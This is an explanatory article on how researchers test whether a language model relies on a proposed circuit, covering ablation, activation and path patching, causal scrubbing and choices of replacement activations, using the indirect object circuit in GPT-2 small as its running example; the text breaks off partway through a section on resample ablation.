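# Testing whether a language model uses a circuit: ablation, patching and the logit gap

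## Circuits, logits and the question a reliance test asks

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour, such as adding two numbers or picking the right name to end a sentence. Circuits are hypotheses from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model does by the computations inside it. To test a proposed circuit, researchers overwrite its internal values while the model runs and measure how much the model's preference for one answer over another changes. If the preference mostly disappears, the model was relying on something the circuit carried, but if it barely changes, the model may not have needed the circuit.

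### From a prompt to logits

Almost every large language model today is a transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

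Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, collects information from the tokens with high weights and writes the result at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. Most reliance tests intervene on these two kinds of component, though a component can also be smaller, such as a single neuron. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes.

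Heads and MLP blocks do not replace the vector at a position. They add their outputs to it, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that enters the first layer, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ add. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component uses it.

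After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and a token with a higher logit always gets a higher probability.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace what one head adds without directly changing the other terms. Components in later layers read the altered stream, though, so their outputs can change too, and a change in layer 3 can reach the logits through any later layer. Unless the researcher blocks some of these routes, a test measures their combined effect.

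### The indirect object task

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

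Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. The templates come in both name orders, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the name in a fixed position. Each name is a single token and therefore has a single logit. Only two answers are plausible, so the model's preference can be measured by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Papers usually call this logit gap the logit difference. A positive gap means the model favours the right name, as GPT-2 small does in more than 99% of the sentences.

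Wang and colleagues treat the model's computation as a graph. The nodes are components, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for the indirect object task contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
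| Previous token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word, "to" | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
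| Name mover heads | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | The last word | Add little in normal running, but replace the name movers when those are knocked out |

To steer the model away from the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads seem to pass along its position more than the name itself. Wang and colleagues overwrote the output of these heads with output from altered sentences. Reversing the information about where the first "John" stood moved the logit gap further than reversing the information about which name it was.

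A person designing a circuit for this task would not have included the negative and backup name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident in its predictions, which would limit its training loss when it is wrong, and that the backup heads come from training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They tested neither idea. Both groups matter for reliance tests because disrupting a negative head makes the logit gap larger and the backup heads can hide the loss of a name mover.

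Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in all their main experiments, so their circuit of 26 heads shows which heads matter when those blocks are working. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task.

### Why observing a component is not enough

A component can be active, and can hold exactly the right information, without affecting the answer. Looking at which components respond to the names is therefore not enough to show which ones the model uses, though it would be much easier than a reliance test. In the undisturbed model, four of the eight backup name movers already attended to the names and wrote output much as the name movers did, but they added only slightly to the logit gap, less than their attention patterns alone would have suggested.

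The same problem affects probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the property is decodable from those activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network to show how little follows from that. The network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and has three hidden units:

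- unit A holds $x + y$
- unit B holds $x + y + z$
- unit C holds $z$

The output is a copy of unit B. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the network outputs 9. Changing unit A from 5 to 0 or 1,000 leaves the output at 9, because no later step uses unit A. A probe can therefore recover $x + y$ perfectly from unit A even though the network doesn't compute its output by first adding $x$ and $y$ there and then adding $z$.

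The result is less tidy in a real model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts with a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of simpler features, and ranks those features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe had picked up some features the model uses and many it hardly uses, and its accuracy could not distinguish between them.

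Barez and colleagues point out that activations can still contain information from earlier processing that no later component uses. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the target property, such as a word's frequency when the target is its part of speech. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about what a model uses, and interventions to test them.

### One test, step by step

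Ablation replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the activation that the same component had on a different input, called the donor input. When researchers draw donors at random, or choose them because they lack the feature in question, patching is also a form of ablation, called resample ablation.

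Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, lay out patching as a short recipe. Applied to the indirect object circuit, it goes like this:

1. Run the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Note the logits of "Mary" and "John" and subtract to get the gap.
2. Run a donor prompt and save the output of every head in the circuit, position by position. Wang and colleagues made donors from the same templates with three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to".
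3. Run the clean prompt again. Whenever the computation reaches a head in the circuit, replace its output with the output saved from the donor run, for the same head at the same position. Let everything else compute as usual.
4. Subtract the new logit of "John" from the new logit of "Mary", and compare this gap with the clean one.

The donor has the same grammar and number of tokens as the clean prompt, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. It has no repeated name, so it gives no reason to prefer one name over another. After the overwrite, the heads can still convey that a name should come next, but not which name. Wang and colleagues patched from individual donors when they traced routes through the model, and used the average over many donors built on the same template when they knocked heads out.

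Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5, a gap of 3.5, and that the run with the overwritten circuit gives them 12.9 and 12.7, a gap of 0.2. The model still predicts a name, but the two names are now almost equally likely, so its choice between them relied on what those heads carried. If the gap had been 3.4 instead, either the choice never depended on those heads or other components made up for their loss, as the backup name movers do when the three main name movers are disabled.

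These steps test whether the circuit is necessary by disrupting it and checking whether the behaviour is lost. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

### Where the method came from

The test is based on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than language models that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

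In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin in the earlier example. They objected that earlier methods could show that information exists in a model but not that it is "actually used by the model". One of their prompts was "The nurse said that", after which one version of GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 0.22 and "he" about 0.03. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" became far more likely than "she". To find out how much of this shift passed through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it would have with "man", which is patching with the "man" sentence as donor. When they did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small, a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much larger effects than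 the rest. They measured the ratio of the two probabilities, whose logarithm is the logit gap between "he" and "she".

In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "Holding flowers" implies "holding plants", but "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". They suspected that the model stores the relation between the two words somewhere and reverses it when the sentence contains "not". If so, swapping the stored vector between two examples should flip the model's answer when the word relations differ and leave it unchanged when they match. In about seven million swaps at one promising location, this prediction held only within subsets of the data,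 the largest containing 98 of the 2,678 examples. Subsets of even 20 examples would almost never have occurred by chance.

Geiger and colleagues made this a general method in 2021 and based it on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. The researcher writes down the suspected algorithm, matches its variables to locations in the network, and checks whether swapping a value in the network gives the same output as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. For example, a researcher might suspect that one location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the value at that location with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The network should then output 4 + 5 + 3, or 12, and any other answer counts against the hypothesis.

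Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the opposite approach, causal tracing, which damages the input and then looks for activations that restore the answer. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle", and then restored activations from the clean run one at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, raised it by an average of 8.7 points.

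Later in 2022, the indirect object study extended the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues into path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while holding other routes fixed. The study used path patching to work backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed into those already found. It described a chain of heads from the names in the prompt to the answer, whereas earlier studies had mostly located places in a model that matter.

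Heimersheim and Nanda treat interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for a single technique. They advise against the name "causal tracing", since some authors use it only for the version with random noise and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. Barez and colleagues give a formula that covers the common core:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

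We run the model $f$ on input $x$ and take some measure $M$ of its output, then run it again with the activations of the components $S$ replaced by other values $\tilde{h}_S$, and subtract the second measurement from the first. Causal tracing starts from the damaged input, so a repair gives a negative difference. The studies otherwise differ mostly in their choice of $S$, $\tilde{h}_S$ and $M$. For $M$, Vig and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities, Geiger and colleagues a label or a sum, Meng and colleagues the probability of one answer, and Wang and colleagues the logit gap.

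## Stating the claim and choosing what to disrupt

"The model uses this circuit" is too vague to test because it could mean that the model fails without the circuit, that the circuit can produce the answer by itself, or that one component in it acts directly on another. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so the researcher has to decide which claim to test before choosing what to overwrite.

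### Disrupting and restoring

Researchers can overwrite activations either to disrupt a behavior or to restore it. To disrupt it, they put donor activations into a clean run, as in the indirect object example. To restore it, as in causal tracing, they put clean activations into a run on a corrupted prompt, which has been altered so that it no longer calls for the right answer. Researchers often call the first method noising and the second denoising.

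In either direction, the researcher can overwrite the circuit or everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the four resulting tests with the outcome that each should have if the circuit is right:

| Claim | Starting run | Part to overwrite | Expected logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the circuit (necessity) | Clean | The circuit | Shrinks |
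| The circuit can produce the answer alone (sufficiency) | Clean | Everything else | Stays large |
| Clean activations in the circuit bring the answer back | Corrupted | The circuit | Returns |
| Clean activations elsewhere do not bring it back | Corrupted | Everything else | Stays small |

Papers call a circuit "sufficient" both when it produces the answer alone and when restoring it brings the answer back, but working alone is the harder test to pass. In a restored run, the components outside the circuit still run, and later ones can use the circuit's clean output to help produce the answer. Miller and colleagues point out that overwriting everything outside the circuit prevents this.

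Heimersheim and Nanda show how misleading restoring can be with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer reads the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Now suppose the corrupted prompt is two random words:

- Restoring the neuron's clean output brings "Prize" back, because the neuron computed that output in a run where the head had already done its work.
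- Restoring only the head's output does nothing, because the neuron still doesn't get "Peace".
- Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word in a clean run loses the answer.

Someone who only restored components one at a time would report a circuit of one neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda say that restoring finds a cross-section of the circuit, which is enough to carry the signal at one stage but does not include everything that produced it.

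### AND gates and OR gates

The two directions also disagree when components work together. Heimersheim and Nanda take three components, A, B and C, of which only C is connected to the output. In an AND gate, C needs both A and B. In an OR gate, either one is enough. Overwriting one component at a time gives these results:

| Component overwritten | AND gate, disrupting | AND gate, restoring | OR gate, disrupting | OR gate, restoring |
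|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer lost | No effect | No effect | Answer returns |
| B | Answer lost | No effect | No effect | Answer returns |
| C | Answer lost | Answer returns | Answer lost | Answer returns |

Suppose A and B feed into C. If C needs both inputs, as in an AND gate, disrupting A switches C off, so the test finds A. Restoring A alone doesn't switch C back on, because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, as in an OR gate, B keeps C on when A is disrupted, so A looks irrelevant even if it normally contributes half of C's input. Restoring A alone does switch C back on. Disrupting one input at a time therefore finds A and B in an AND gate but misses them in an OR gate, and restoring one at a time does the reverse.

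Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which each input adds separately to C. Disrupting and restoring each find all the inputs to such a gate. They used these differences to sort the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They labelled a connection AND if only disrupting found it, OR if only restoring found it, and additive if both did.

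To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and for additive connections the second removal did substantial further damage. The OR result is weak evidence, because they gave that label to connections that disruption had already missed. More convincingly, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same known function, whereas AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. The sorting also requires the two searches to return circuits of about the same size, or additive connections get the wrong label.

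*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports both patterns in language models at different stages of training. Removing one head from an identified circuit typically cut the capability to 5% of its baseline, while removing a random head from outside the circuit left it at 99% to 102%. By the end of training, however, no single head was necessary in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, where accuracy stayed at 0.95 whichever head was removed. In the larger, later models, destroying the capability required removing three heads together. A researcher who tested heads one by one would have found a circuit early in training and nothing at the end, though the model could still do the task.

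Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that works alone needs every connection in each AND gate but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal breaks the behaviour needs every connection in each OR gate but only one from each AND gate. So researchers who trim a circuit until it only just works alone will tend to discard alternative connections in OR gates. Disrupting the trimmed circuit may then barely affect the model, because the model can still use those connections. That result would be evidence against the claim that the model needs the circuit, but not against the claim that the circuit can do the job.

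Both tests are therefore worth running. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that distinguishes "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, from "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. They searched by restoring, and kept the smallest set of connections that recovered 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This set contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. The search could establish only sufficiency, so they tested necessity by removing the connections. They concluded that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

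### Disrupting one connection

Suppose disrupting head A lowers the logit gap, and a later head B reads from A. A might affect the answer only through B, or it might write to the answer directly while B just strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases, but path patching can.

In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues measured what a sending head contributes to a receiving head as follows:

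1. Run the clean prompt and the donor prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output taken from the donor run. Hold all other attention heads at their clean values, but let the MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute. Save what the receiver would have computed from this altered input.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to the saved value and everything after it computing as usual. Compare the logit gap with the clean one.

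Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 removes any influence that reaches the receiver through another attention head. Influence that passes through an MLP block still counts, so "direct" here means "not through another head". Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the logits by using the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to claims about any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs add to a running sum. If we give each path its own copy of the input, the network computes

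$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies of the input are the same, this is the original network. To test the claim that $f_1$ ignores what $f_0$ writes, we replace $x_3$ with a different input, the donor, and leave the other three copies alone. If the claim is true, the output shouldn't change. In general, we keep the original input on the paths claimed to be important and give all the others the donor input.

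To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the change in output when only the supposedly unimportant paths get the donor with the change when the donor replaces the input everywhere:

$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average change, unimportant paths replaced}}{\text{average change, all paths replaced}}\right) \times 100\%$$

They tried this on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", for example, a model can predict "bad" by finding the earlier "so" and copying the next word. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each word with the one before it, and the induction head searches for the mark that matches the current word. They tested this account in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, scoring it on a scale where 0% meant it did no better than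 the claim that induction heads don't matter. The account explained only 28% of the effect. It had the right heads but left out many of the paths that carry information to them. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the word at their own position, along with a few related changes, raised the score to 49%.

### Choosing the size and scope of the test

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any test of this kind. Two of them, the direction and whether to overwrite the circuit or its complement, produce the four tests above. The other four are the replacement value, the unit of the circuit, the token positions, and whether to overwrite a whole component or a connection. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

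The unit to disrupt can be as large as a layer or as small as a neuron or a learned feature, such as one extracted by a sparse autoencoder. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, then moving to smaller ones, and leaving path patching until last. Large units are quicker to test, but finding the same large units in two circuits is weaker evidence that the circuits are the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistently the same parts recur in Gemma-2-2B's circuits for a task. For circuits made of whole components, the score was 91% to 100% on every task. For circuits made of features, at one typical setting, it was 22% and 29% on two tasks that involve copying and 2% to 5% on three others. A claim that the model "uses the same circuit" each time may therefore be true of heads and MLP blocks but false of the features inside them.

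The choice between overwriting components and overwriting connections should match the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues point out that the indirect object study described a circuit of specific connections but tested its sufficiency by overwriting whole heads, which leaves the connections largely untested. Overwriting full paths from input to output is the most precise option, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them is often impractical.

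Token positions matter because a head may do different things at different positions. The duplicate token heads in the indirect object circuit act at the second "John". To test a claim about that position, overwriting the heads everywhere is too broad, because a fall in the logit gap could come from losing what they do there or what they do elsewhere in the sentence. Overwriting them at only one position tests a narrower claim, but a researcher who picks the wrong position will miss the circuit.

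Finally, researchers can overwrite components one at a time or all together. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend overwriting single components to explore a model and the whole proposed circuit to confirm a hypothesis. The effects of single overwrites don't add up to the effect of overwriting the whole circuit because of OR gates, where any one of several components is enough to produce the output.

### A lost answer and a predicted answer

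In most of the tests so far, we predict only that the model will lose its preference for the right answer. Many kinds of damage can cause that, including damage to parts with no special role in the task. With a better-designed donor, we can also predict which answer the model should give instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Suppose we overwrite some activations with those from "The Louvre is in". If these activations carry the identity of the landmark, the model should move towards "Paris". General damage could make "Rome" less likely, but it probably wouldn't make "Paris" in particular more likely. A shift to "Paris" is evidence about what the activations carry, as well as whether the model depends on them. Other replacement prompts can test for other information. For example, an Italian version of the prompt changes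 the language but keeps the landmark, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" changes which fact the model has to retrieve.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used both kinds of test on subject-verb agreement. "The key to the cabinet" calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are". Write $G^{b}$ for the logit gap between "is" and "are" on the "key" sentence and $G^{s}$ for the same gap on the "keys" sentence, which should be negative. For a set of components $C$, they define

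$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

Both scores come from running the "key" sentence with the activations of $C$ replaced. Necessity uses average activations, and sufficiency uses activations from the "keys" sentence. Suppose the gap is 3 on "key" and −3 on "keys". If averaging reduces the gap to 0.6, necessity is 2.4 / 3, or 80%. If swapping takes the gap to −1.2, sufficiency is 4.2 / 6, or 70%. The model now prefers "are" because the swap adds information favoring "are", which averaging doesn't do even when it removes the information favoring "is".

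Yao and colleagues' sufficiency score does not require the circuit to work alone. They avoided that test because it is hard to define the rest of the circuit when the candidate is a single component. In Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to capture most of the agreement signal.

With a donor that predicts an answer, researchers can also test what the parts of a head do. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to decide where to attend, then collects values from there. *A Implies B* (2024) applies this test to short logic puzzles with rules such as "A and B implies C" and "D implies E". If A is true, B is false and D is true, a proof about C should start with B, and a proof about E should start with D. Changing only the variable in the question from C to E should therefore change the first word from B to D. In Gemma-2-9B, overwriting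 one head's query moved the output strongly towards the donor's answer, which suggests that the head uses the question to find the right rule. For a later head, overwriting the value had an effect but overwriting the query didn't, so that head seems to attend to the same place each time and pass on the information it finds there.

Even when the patch produces the predicted answer, some ambiguity remains. A shift to "Paris" could mean that the patched activations carry "Louvre", "France" or "Paris" itself, and distinguishing these requires more donor prompts. The test also becomes trivial if the patch replaces too much. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always produces the donor's answer, because the model computes its logits from that alone.

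### Causal scrubbing

In the strictest test in this family, researchers state what every component in the circuit represents, then make all the replacements their hypothesis allows at once. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Unlike a test with a Louvre donor, it uses only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places it in the same theory as activation patching and path patching.

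Redwood Research explains the method with a small network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, and component D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. A fourth component, C, and the third number supposedly don't matter. The test then goes like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

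1. Draw a reference input, such as 5, 6, 7. According to the hypothesis, D should be true.
2. Draw another input for which D should also be true, such as 1, 9, 2. If the hypothesis is right, D's activation on this input is as good as the original.
3. Rebuild that activation from new parts. On 1, 9, 2, A's check fails and B's succeeds. So take A's activation from an input whose first number is also 3 or less, such as 2, 8, 5, and B's from an input whose second number is also above 3, such as 0, 6, 1.
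4. Replace everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant with values from random inputs. This covers C, the second and third numbers as A receives them, and the first and third as B receives them.
5. Let D compute its output from these pieces. Repeat with many reference inputs and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

In a deeper network, step 3 repeats at each layer back to the input, so a single output may combine pieces of many inputs (up to 51 in one of Redwood Research's experiments). If the model relies on information that the hypothesis leaves out, the replacements will probably scramble that information, and performance will fall.

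An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* turns the result into a percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model's predictions fit the correct labels, so lower is better:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the researcher randomly reassigns the labels. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well on average as the original.

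Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis specified three heads and what each one checks. The score was 88% when the researchers added a claim about how two of the heads get their information, 84% when they instead added a claim about the third, and 72% when they added both. On induction, the standard account scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after several changes, including letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

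These percentages are hard to interpret. According to the appendix, the score is not very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%. Zero is easy to beat because it corresponds to the loss after shuffling, when the model confidently gives wrong answers. A sensible guess made without any information has a lower loss, so a hypothesis can score above zero while explaining nothing about individual inputs. The score also compares averages, so a hypothesis that makes some predictions better and others worse can look accurate. A hypothesis that leaves out components that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers, can seem to explain the whole behaviour when it doesn't.

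Vague hypotheses also have an advantage, because a more specific claim allows more replacements and usually scores lower, as in the parentheses results. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component allows no replacements and scores 100%. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

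A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He thought they were low enough to show that the explanations were incomplete, but he couldn't tell from them how much that mattered. He proposed judging explanations by whether people could use them, for example to construct inputs that make the model fail. The low scores were part of the reason the group later stopped working on interpretability.

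## Choosing the replacement activations

Overwriting an activation removes information and gives the rest of the model a new value to compute with. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two effects deletion and spoofing. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels using a single component. If we could delete only the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. If we instead insert the component's activation from an input with the other label, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer. Both results show that the classifier relies on the component, but the second change is much larger because the classifier has also received false information.

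Spoofing can also give the model contradictory information, which makes later activations off-distribution, meaning unlike any that occurred in training. Li and Janson point out that almost every overwrite is off-distribution in a strict sense. A neuron's value usually follows from the values of the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone creates a combination that no real input produces. This is harmless if later components respond to the new value as they would have to the old one, but it becomes a problem if they respond as if the new value were a strong signal of something else.

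### Zero and the dataset mean

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It needs no other inputs and works on any prompt. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, zeroing a head is the same as leaving it out of the sum.

Zero ablation can disrupt later layers because they learned to work with the head's usual output. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector even though it carries no information about the current prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation in its main experiments but describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model". Zero is not arbitrary for a model trained with dropout, which has learned to treat it as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson warn that dropout also encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes a behaviour harder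 to locate.

Zero ablation can also lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds that the circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes does worse on new prompts. In one group of these misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score under zero ablation performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other.

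Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many prompts. This keeps whatever the component always adds and removes what varies. If everything after the component were linear, no other constant would keep the model's output closer to the original in average squared distance. Real models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor replacement, and it may be a vector that no input produces.

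The result depends heavily on which prompts go into the average. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence to label. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A difference of 2 nats means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. For single-token labels, this difference is the logit gap. To test their circuit in Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 heads and overwrote all the others at the last position.

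When the heads outside the circuit were replaced with their average outputs over ordinary text, the logit gap on one set of labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads instead of the circuit gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from none. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts, and replacing about a thousand heads with them pushed the residual stream away from any input the late layers had received before. With averages over matching prompts, the test did distinguish the circuit from random heads.

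Averages can also leak information. Researchers usually take a separate mean at each token position, so if one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is its own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Gaussian noise

Meng and colleagues used random noise to corrupt the prompt in causal tracing. With this method, the researcher doesn't need to write a second prompt. However, a noisy input has no right answer of its own, so the researcher has to choose the rival answer for the logit gap. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer.

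*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise with token swaps, which replace the important words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of adjacent MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swaps. A researcher using noise would have reported that the fact was concentrated in those layers, but the swaps showed little sign of this. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper result.

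They then tried both methods on the indirect object task, corrupting only the second "John" and restoring one head at a time. Scored by the probability of the right name, the two methods flagged different heads:

| Group in the circuit | Found with token swaps | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover heads | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
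| Negative name mover heads | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Noise also made one of the duplicate token heads look harmful, although this head normally helps by signalling that "John" is a repeat. Zhang and Nanda found that the head had largely stopped attending to the first "John". It is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly as input.

Noise also made the name movers less selective. On clean prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object, and with swaps they did the same for the new indirect object. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit gap after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's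 normal operation as well as hiding the name. They recommended swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists, and noise has since become uncommon.

### Activations from an unrelated input

The simplest form of resample ablation takes the replacement activations from a random donor prompt. The model actually produced these activations, unlike a mean. They contain no information about the current prompt, because the researcher chose the donor independently of it.

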